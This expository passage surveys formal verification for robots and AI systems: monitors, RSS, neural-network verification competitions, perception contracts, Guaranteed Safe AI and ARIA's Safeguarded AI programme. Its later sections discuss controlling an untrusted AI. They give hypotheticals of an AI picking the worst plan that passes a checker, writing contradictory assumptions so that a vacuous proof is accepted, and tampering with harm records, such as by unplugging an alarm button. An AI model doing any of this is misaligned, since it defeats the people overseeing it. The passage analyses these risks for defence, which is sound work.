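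The monitor and the backup have to keep working when the main controller fails. If all three run on one processor and the main controller freezes it, nothing applies the brakes. The backup action must also be safe. A care robot in a corridor can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. A car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, and a humanoid on the stairs falls over if it cuts its motors. Designers of these machines have to verify a more capable backup, such as one that drives the car to the hard shoulder.

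A cautious monitor may also hand control to the backup so often that the machine performs no better than the backup alone. Zheng and colleagues recommend intermediate fallbacks for robots in open surroundings, where they consider complete verification infeasible. The robot could continue with fewer functions, keep to a smaller area or ask a person for help. These fallbacks can keep the robot useful, but each needs its own safety argument.

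### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in traffic can't make itself safe by stopping, because other drivers may run into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a more limited guarantee, that a car following a precise set of driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), should never cause a crash. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted a common standard that regulators could check.

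The rule for following another car is the braking rule with one change. The car in front also needs some distance to stop, so the car behind can subtract it:

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, and b_f is the hardest that car is assumed to brake. If both cars drive at 10 metres per second and the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the front car needs at least 6.25 metres to stop. The car behind then has to keep 5.2 metres away instead of 11.4. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. Another requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing a different crash.

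*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in KeYmaera X that cars don't collide if they follow a model's rules for driving one behind the other. The study then converts the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and runs the code in a simulator. Monitors derived from the model measure how closely the simulated cars match it, which can reveal mistakes in the model.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that there would be no accidents if every car obeyed the RSS rules. But most drivers on real roads have never heard of these rules, so a single car that obeys them is guaranteed only not to be to blame for an accident. Critics object that this does not guarantee safety.

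Suppose the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. The car behind has kept its 5.2 metres, but that distance was calculated on the assumption that the car in front would need 6.25 metres to stop. The car behind hits the wreck at about 8 metres per second even if it brakes as the rule requires, so its passengers may be badly hurt although it has broken no rule.

Defenders of RSS can reply that no manufacturer could keep a stronger guarantee, since no software can save a car stuck in a traffic jam from a lorry that comes up behind it too fast. They can add that RSS requires more than not being at fault, because a car must also avoid crashes caused by others where possible. This is a good answer for the traffic jam but not for the lorry ahead, because the car could have kept 11.4 metres away from it.

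Keeping that distance reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 3,700 an hour with gaps of 5.2 metres, and about 2,300 with gaps of 11.4 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps. The choice of b_f therefore depends on how much delay people will accept to prevent a rare kind of crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* likewise treats RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

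A car that brakes sharply whenever it gets too close to the car ahead may cause the driver behind to hit it, yet never be to blame. A proof about blame would not reveal this problem, but Waymo's safety comparisons would, because they count crashes that were someone else's fault.

Robots that work indoors raise the same issue. The 2016 ground-robot study describes a stronger property than passive safety, called passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to stop and to leave other moving things enough room to stop. For a person who walks at 2 metres per second, reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 metres per second squared, the robot must leave another 2 metres. According to a footnote, if the person fails to stop in that space, "the obstacle is to blame and our robot is still considered safe".

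For the care robot, the obstacle is an elderly woman. If the robot stops outside her bathroom at night, she could walk into it in the dark and break her hip. The robot would still have satisfied both properties, because it wasn't moving and had left her enough space to stop. To prevent this, the maker could require the robot to keep out of doorways or turn on a light when it stops, but somebody has to think of these rules and add them to the specification.

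## Can the neural networks inside such machines be verified?

The maker of the care robot can put a verified safety filter behind a neural network and ignore how the network works. But the robot also uses networks to estimate where the woman is, and the filter relies on those estimates. The maker may therefore want a proof about those networks.

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, using parameters that training has adjusted. A typical proof about a network N has the form

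for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

where X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. For a network that steers by laser distances, X could be all readings that show something less than 0.40 metres ahead, and Y all commands except "forward". Verifiers search for an input in X whose output is outside Y. If they find one, the maker has a counterexample to study. If they show that none exists, they have proved the statement for every input in X, even if there are infinitely many.

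### Bounds on a tiny network

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the maker wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Bound propagation carries the range of possible values through the network step by step:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
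2. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This proves y ≤ 2, which is true but not good enough. The real maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be positive. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the terms as if they had separate inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" of this kind, although they work well in practice.

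Splitting the problem into two cases gives the right answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both terms with their lines gives

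y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. The best current verifiers calculate linear bounds like these and split where the bounds are too loose.

### Why exact verification is expensive

A verifier may have to split the problem into two cases for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, so k such ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases. With 300, that is about 10⁹⁰. Usually, many of the network's ReLUs have inputs that stay on one side of zero throughout the region being checked, so they need no split, and a good bound can settle a large group of the remaining cases at once.

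In the worst case, though, verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if all three are false. A network can compute many such conditions and add up the results, while other ReLUs detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Whether the sum can reach its maximum then depends on whether all the conditions can be true together, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Nobody therefore knows how to build a verifier that is fast on every network.

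Particular puzzles can still be easy. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all of the competition's 100 puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. They tried it on a version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, that replaces the table of scores with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Under one property, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another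 aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Researchers still use ten such properties as a test. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

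The main track of the competition had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the required property in 1,982 tasks, or 59 per cent of the total, and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The 59 per cent doesn't measure how safe networks are, because the designers of some tasks included failures on purpose. The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

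| Network | Property | Parameters | Tasks settled | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | a simulated drone moves towards stable flight | 275 | 80 of 80 | 68 |
| ACAS Xu | the advice suits the encounter | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign readers | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |
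| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its tasks are easier because they change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of its size, yet the winner settled only 62 per cent of their tasks. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers had also removed the easiest vision transformer tasks.

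Another verifier, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 transformer tasks. But the designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so a faulty program that always answered "holds" would probably have done as well. Ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition counted as incorrect.

The traffic-sign result shows that a high accuracy score does not guarantee that a network can handle small changes to an image. These networks read between 82 and 96 per cent of German signs correctly. Yet in 36 of the 45 tasks, α,β-CROWN found an altered image that the network misread, even though no colour value had changed by more than 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the other nine tasks it gave no answer.

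Of the 13 verifiers in the competition, 8 gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so a network can narrowly violate a property that a verifier has proved. The organisers would eventually like every verifier to output a proof that another program can check, but they don't require this yet, so users have to trust the verifier. People can now produce verifiers quickly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months to develop with an AI coding agent and settled 3,108 tasks without an incorrect answer.

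### The size of the networks that drive robots

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. SmolVLA, a small one, has about 450 million parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as the biggest vision transformer in the table. π0, a widely used one, has about 3.3 billion, roughly 43,000 times as many. Both models also contain transformers.

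Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider such models far beyond the reach of existing verifiers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. Many verifiers handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with ReLU or similar functions, while the best robot controllers use transformers and diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise. According to the survey, progress is likely to come mostly from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilistic ones that cover a short time. The survey also describes falsification, which works on much larger systems but only looks for failures, without trying to prove that there are none.

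The newest robots add a general-purpose model on top. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a design in which a model such as GPT-6 Astra interprets the request, calls a vision-language-action model as a tool, and checks the result. It can also write a new program and have the robot run it. If the woman asks for the blue cup instead of the red one, part of the software that controls the arm may not exist until she speaks. A verifier could check that program before it runs, but the maker can't check it before selling the robot.

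### No formula for a child

Another obstacle, which faster computers wouldn't remove, is specifying what to prove. Suppose the woman's grandchildren visit and the family wants a proof that the robot detects every child. The region X would then have to contain every image that shows a child, and nobody knows a formula for that set. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither single pixels nor the activity inside a network has a meaning that a specification could refer to.

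If someone wrote a program that correctly decided whether an image shows a child, the robot could use that program and wouldn't need the network. The maker could instead use a second network to define which images show a child, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both might miss a child dressed as a ghost.

For this reason, the image tasks in the competition use a more modest property. The designers take a picture with a known label, let each pixel change slightly, and ask for a proof that the label stays the same. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, all of which look almost identical. In one set of tasks for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres, which the care robot covers in about 12 millionths of a second. The winner proved the property in 93 of the 100 tasks and found counterexamples in six. Some of these counterexamples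 may be images that no camera movement could produce, because the tasks let every pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest value.

Researchers can cover larger changes by replacing the camera with a network that generates images. One set of tasks does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The image generator takes four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two that represent everything else that alters the view. The verifier can then work with ranges of positions instead of pixels. Nine verifiers settled all 60 tasks and proved in 59 that the controller's output stayed close to a simple linear rule.

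Such a proof covers only the images that the drawing network can produce, and two numbers probably can't represent every shadow, puddle and fuel truck. Counterexamples can also be hard to interpret. In a similar set of tasks, one network draws a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The best verifiers found 12 cases in which the estimate could fall outside the permitted range. In each case, the estimating network may have misjudged the distance, or the drawing network may have put the car in the wrong place.

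### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois avoids having to define what an image shows. Quanta Magazine describes their method, which uses a perception contract, a statement that the error of the perception system stays within a certain range under certain conditions. The proof has three parts:

1. Assume perfect perception and prove that the controller keeps the machine safe.
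2. Work out how large an error the controller can tolerate while remaining safe.
3. Collect evidence that the perception network's errors stay within that range.

The magazine compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 below the limit will never speed.

Suppose the corridor robot's network estimates the free distance from camera images with an error of at most 0.10 metres. The robot needs 0.40 metres to react and stop, so the maker programs it to drive on only if the estimate is at least 0.50. The true distance is then at least 0.40, and the stopping theorem applies. If the error can reach 0.50 metres at night, the robot needs an estimate of at least 0.90 then. The proof doesn't refer to pixels, and it holds for any network whose error stays within the assumed bound.

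The evidence that the network keeps to it is statistical, so the limits of the 3/n rule and of conformal prediction apply too. In early 2024, when the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told the magazine that one of the biggest challenges was determining how uncertain the estimates are.

Objects that the network overlooks are especially hard to cover in a contract. If a child is standing 1 metre away and the network reports 5 metres of empty corridor, the error is 4 metres. A contract that allowed errors that large would keep the robot in its dock, so any practical contract has to assume that the network doesn't overlook people. The family wanted proof of that assumption, but the maker can support it only with tests.

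### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Verifiers treat a network as a series of arithmetic operations, but someone who knows what those operations achieve can sometimes give a much shorter proof. The network above computes the difference between its inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so y ≤ 1.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on how often the transformers were right. The simplest proof runs a network on every possible input, which takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof covers many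 inputs at once by using an explanation of the network, for example that it pays most attention to the largest number.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, measuring the proof's length and how close the proved lower limit on accuracy came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits. But at a given length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a better limit, so the quality of the proof also measures how well people understand the network. The main obstacle was noise in the parameters that no explanation accounted for. Each bit of noise has little effect, but a short proof has to assume that all of them push the answer in the same wrong direction.

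Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks.

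Both tasks have a right answer that a short program can calculate. Using the same method to prove how often a robot's vision network detects children would require a definition of a correct detection and an explanation of a network with billions of parameters. For robots, the approach is still a research idea.

### Smaller networks or unverified ones

One response to these limits is to use networks that verifiers can handle. In theory, this needn't reduce accuracy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports a proof that every network has a close approximation for which even simple interval bounds work well, but constructing that approximation probably takes exponential effort.

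In practice, training a network to be verifiable makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition correctly classifies 83.5 per cent of the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, whereas good ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. For 66 per cent of the photos, the winning verifier could also prove that the answer stays right if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57 per cent of the photos correctly, and its answer is proved to stay right for 35 per cent. This would be a bad exchange for a child detector, because the robot would overlook more children in return for a guarantee about tiny changes to pixels.

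Small networks are better suited to control, where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. Corsi, Kim and Fox divide the robot's software accordingly. A large model processes the images and the instruction, and summarises the task in a few numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety network takes these numbers and readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. The safety network has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters in the version that uses SmolVLA.

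The verifier then looks for sensor readings at which the small network acts safely no matter what numbers the large model sends. At those readings, a hallucination in the large model can't make the robot drive into a wall that the laser has measured. The maker can also replace the large model without repeating the proof. At all other readings, a filter checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

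The verifier finds these safe regions partly by sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. For example, there may be a very high probability that no more than 0.1 per cent of the certified region is unsafe. If the robot met all readings equally often, it would act unsafely there in at most one step in 1,000. But a care robot spends most of its day in a few places. If some readings occur 50 times as often as they would if spread evenly, the limit rises to one step in 20. In tests in three simulated settings, the robots broke no safety rule with the filter on, and one of the controllers also worked on a real wheeled robot without further training.

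The other response is to leave every network unverified and rely on a filter alone. Corsi and colleagues object that checking every action takes time, that the replacement action may complete the task poorly, and that nobody knows before deployment how often the filter will intervene. These are good reasons to verify a small network as well, but they concern speed and usefulness more than safety. Verifying the small network also leaves nearly everything else unverified, since SmolVLA has about 225,000 times as many parameters. For robots that run on large models, both responses therefore depend on proving something about the parts around the large model.

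Those parts work with distances, and a laser can't distinguish a toddler from a suitcase. The robot can still avoid hitting children without recognising them if it allows for sudden movement by everything it measures, although it will sometimes wait unnecessarily for a suitcase. But it has to recognise the woman to give the pills to the right person, and a guarantee about distances doesn't cover that.

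## Can a trusted checker guarantee the actions of an untrusted AI?

Verifiers can't yet handle the large networks that drive robots, but the maker of the care robot may not need them to. A separate program could check each action a network proposes and allow only those it can prove acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues built a general design on this idea, called Guaranteed Safe AI. The safety filters on humanoids check distances or forces, whereas this design would cover any effect on people that someone can describe mathematically.

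### The design and its levels

The formal definition starts with a policy π, the AI's rule for choosing actions. For each situation and action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It gives a set because the designers may not know the right probabilities. The specification assigns π and m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets scalded, and the verifier V calculates or estimates that number. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range, for example

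V(π, m) < θ

The limit θ should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

The verifier judges what the AI's actions lead to in the world model, so it doesn't matter how the AI was built. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be easier for people to write than a readable policy. For instance, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But a home has no comparable set of written rules, so the comparison is less encouraging there.

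They grade each part of the design by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
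| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The corridor proof is at level 10 because anyone can check it by hand, but its specification is only at level 3, and full alignment would need a specification at level 7. A strong verifier also can't make up for a weak world model. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody understands (level 1), even a perfect proof shows only that the robot behaves well in the simulator.

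One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Its specification includes cleaning, fetching things, adapting to a person's needs and ensuring that nobody is harmed. Its world model covers the layouts of homes, household tasks and the robot's own limits. Somebody would still have to turn this outline into mathematics, and the world model doesn't mention the people who live in the home.

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved in that model holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the care robot takes ten steps a second. The specification then has at least a 96 per cent chance of holding for an hour, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 42 per cent for a day. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving the system for limited periods and watching for signs that the model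 is wrong.

Some proponents answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model, so such models must be possible. However, the AI's model might be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read, whereas the verifier needs one that people can check. The argument also applies only to deliberate plans, and a robot with a poor model of the world can scald someone by accident.

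### One trip with the tea

Suppose the woman asks for tea while standing 5 metres from the robot, and in the world model she can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The specification requires the robot to stop before she can reach it.

1. The AI proposes to drive towards her at 0.8 metres per second for two seconds and then brake. It attaches a proof that this is safe.
2. The verifier checks the proof against the world model. The robot would cover up to 1.6 metres while driving and 0.32 metres while braking, which takes 2.8 seconds in all. The woman could come 5.6 metres closer in that time. The total is 7.52 metres and only 5 are free, so the proof must contain a mistake.
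3. The verifier refuses the plan, and the robot stays where it is.
4. The AI now proposes to drive for half a second and then brake. The robot would cover 0.72 metres in 1.3 seconds, and the woman could cover 2.6. The total is 3.32 metres, so the verifier accepts.
5. The robot sets off while the AI prepares its next plan. If the verifier approves that plan in time, it replaces the braking. Otherwise the robot stops.

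The verifier works the same way whether the first proof was an honest mistake or an attempt at deception. But an AI with bad aims could choose the worst of the plans that pass. For example, it could bring the tea cold every day, because this specification covers only collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a rough substitute for "harm" may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy it. A specification for an untrusted AI therefore has to be more accurate than one for a cooperative machine.

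### Why checking is easier than finding

Most people would have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If an AI has ten options at each step of a 50-step proof, it faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but the checker only has to go through the 50 steps it receives. If the AI can divide the problem into two halves of 25 steps, it faces only 2 × 10²⁵ sequences.

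*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. Its proof checker has only about 300 lines of code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. People can therefore rely on a proof they don't understand, provided they understand the checker and the statement it has checked, so an untrusted AI can supply both the plan and the proof.

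Checking is quick only if the proof is reasonably short, though. A proof that goes through 2³⁰⁰ cases of a neural network one by one would take too long to find or check. The AI may also need more time to find a proof than the robot can wait. For fast movements, the maker can prove a general rule in advance, as in the corridor, and have the robot check only an inequality while it drives.

An AI can also supply a certificate, a mathematical object that makes a property easy to check, such as the invariant in the corridor proof. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates when a system is too complicated for people to find a certificate by hand. Checking such a certificate means verifying the network, so the network has to be small enough for existing tools to handle.

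### Is proof the only way to control general AI?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the much stronger claim that provable systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s and which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Drones, robots and laboratory machines would also contain secure hardware that requires a proof before each dangerous action. In the care robot, a chip would keep the arm's motors switched off until it had checked the proof. The AI could write the code and the proof, but people would have to keep control of the checker.

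Their argument has four steps:

1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.
2. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorem, shows that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. If a safety property has no proof, the axioms therefore allow some case in which it fails.
3. A powerful AI may find that case, and a malicious one would exploit it.
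4. People therefore need systems whose safety has a proof.

The third step is the weak one, because a case the axioms allow may be impossible in reality. The corridor model lets the woman move at 2 metres per second, so it allows no proof that the robot can safely drive at full speed with 1.5 metres clear. But if she never walks faster than half a metre per second, she is in no danger, and no AI can exploit a speed she can't reach. The argument would work only if the model matched reality exactly. If the model leaves out something that can happen, a system could have a proof and still be unsafe.

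Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could in theory be safe even if nobody has proved it. But they argue that people couldn't be sure it was safe, because a clever adversary can fake other evidence. This is a good reason to want proofs against a superhuman opponent, but it doesn't show that every other method would fail.

They also appeal to physical law, writing that secure hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. Physical laws limit every AI, but the limits are often too loose to help. If the care robot's battery holds 500 watt-hours, conservation of energy guarantees that the robot can never release more than that without recharging, but this equals the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at about 176 kilometres per hour. A useful limit depends on facts about a particular motor and chip, such as whether the factory built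 them as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the problems researchers still have to solve.

They expect provable programs to be mostly ordinary code, which other AI systems produce by translating what neural networks have learned. Such translation is still only a hope for the vision networks in a robot. They answer that provable safety can start with properties that are easy to specify, such as a computer not letting anyone log in without valid credentials.

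### A cautious bound from competing theories

A proof needs a world model that people already trust. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what a checker can do when several models fit the data and nobody knows which one is right. Their answer is to allow an action only when every model predicts a low risk. If one of the models is right, the true risk must then be low too.

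Some members are more credible than others, so the method weights each theory by its posterior probability. This is proportional to how plausible the theory was at the start (its prior probability) times how well it predicted the data. Suppose the care robot is about to hand the woman a hot cup, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of a scald |
|---|---|---|
| Her grip is steady | 90% | 0.1% |
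| Her hands shake in the morning | 8% | 5% |
| She can't see the cup on her left side | 2% | 30% |

The weighted average is a risk of about 1.1 per cent. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those above it. The bound is the highest risk among the theories kept. If α is 0.05, the method drops the third theory, because its probability of 2 per cent is less than 5 per cent of the total, and the bound is 5 per cent. If α is 0.01, the third theory stays and the bound is 30 per cent. If the maker accepts a risk of up to 2 per cent, the robot would hand over the cup if it used the average, but would put it on the table if it used the cautious method.

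Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The true risk is then never above the bound. If the true theory started with a probability of 10 per cent and the maker accepts a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.005. If the theory started at one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and the list may then include very far-fetched theories. The maker doesn't know which theory is true, so it can only guess how small α needs to be.

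The theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If the woman's new pills make her drowsy and no candidate theory includes that effect, every theory might give a risk of 0.1 per cent and be wrong. More data would favour the theories closest to the truth, but even those could underestimate the danger.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers and a hidden rule with 1,024 possible settings. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. With a very small α, the method prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every action, so the player earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. With values in between, it did about as well as the simple average.

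The experiment also shows why the risk allowed for each action must be very low. With a limit of 10 per cent, even a checker that knew the true rule allowed frequent explosions. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be about 93 per cent.

An AI could also try to interfere with the data. The theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes a record of harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. A small α keeps both theories on the list, so if the robot considers unplugging the woman's alarm button, this can still count as harm under the first theory, even though the second predicts no record of harm.

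The method isn't ready for use in a robot. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to calculate the probabilities fast enough, how to avoid excessive caution, and how to stop an AI from finding loopholes in the estimate.

### Has AI made proofs cheap?

Guaranteed Safe AI requires that someone can produce the proofs. The original verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C code. *PROMISE* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code in CertiKOS, another verified system.

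Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI might soon prove properties of programs much faster and better than people could. Early tests were discouraging, with GPT-4 proving 27 per cent of 340 selected theorems from seL4. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small model trained for the purpose proved 52 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of 77.6 per cent. The three tests used different theorems, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

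He and colleagues built a program that works much like the robot's verifier. A small language model suggests the next step of a proof, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks it. The program repairs steps that fail, drops any line of argument for which it finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising one. However many mistakes the language model makes, Isabelle accepts only valid steps. He and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. Isabelle rejected both models' proofs, partly because they relied on earlier results that didn't exist.

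When people and the program worked together, the experts' proof-writing effort fell by 71 per cent on average. If that saving applied to all 20 person-years, verifying seL4 would still take nearly six. *PROMISE* judged in April 2026 that such methods were still far from able to handle large projects. General-purpose models have improved since these tests, so today's best systems would probably do better. The forecast looks largely right about the direction, though these results don't show that AI can verify a whole system with little human effort.

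They also understate the work that remains, because people had already written the statements to prove. A large proof consists of thousands of smaller results, and much of the work is deciding which ones are needed. Someone also has to write the specification. The simplest one for seL4 describes what a kernel should do in about 3,000 lines, and nobody has a comparable document for a care robot in a home.

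For a robot, most of the difficulty would remain even if proofs took no effort. The corridor proof takes a few lines, but the maker still has to measure the brakes, decide how fast the woman might move and find out whether the sensor detects her walking frame. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

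An AI that also wrote those assumptions could make the proof worthless. Suppose it assumed that the corridor is at least 2 metres wide and at most 1 metre wide. No corridor satisfies both, so any conclusion follows from them, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that the robot never hits anyone. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because the code has to be right in every case. This argument applies once people have fixed the statement to prove.

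### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let advanced AI act in the physical world only under mathematical guarantees, and to try it on problems such as balancing energy networks. It hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade other countries to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

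In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple said each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought that the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents and people write models and specifications and check proofs.

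The programme later also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. Ammann, now the director, wrote in the May 2026 revised plan that quick international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple also pointed out that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI will change society soon.

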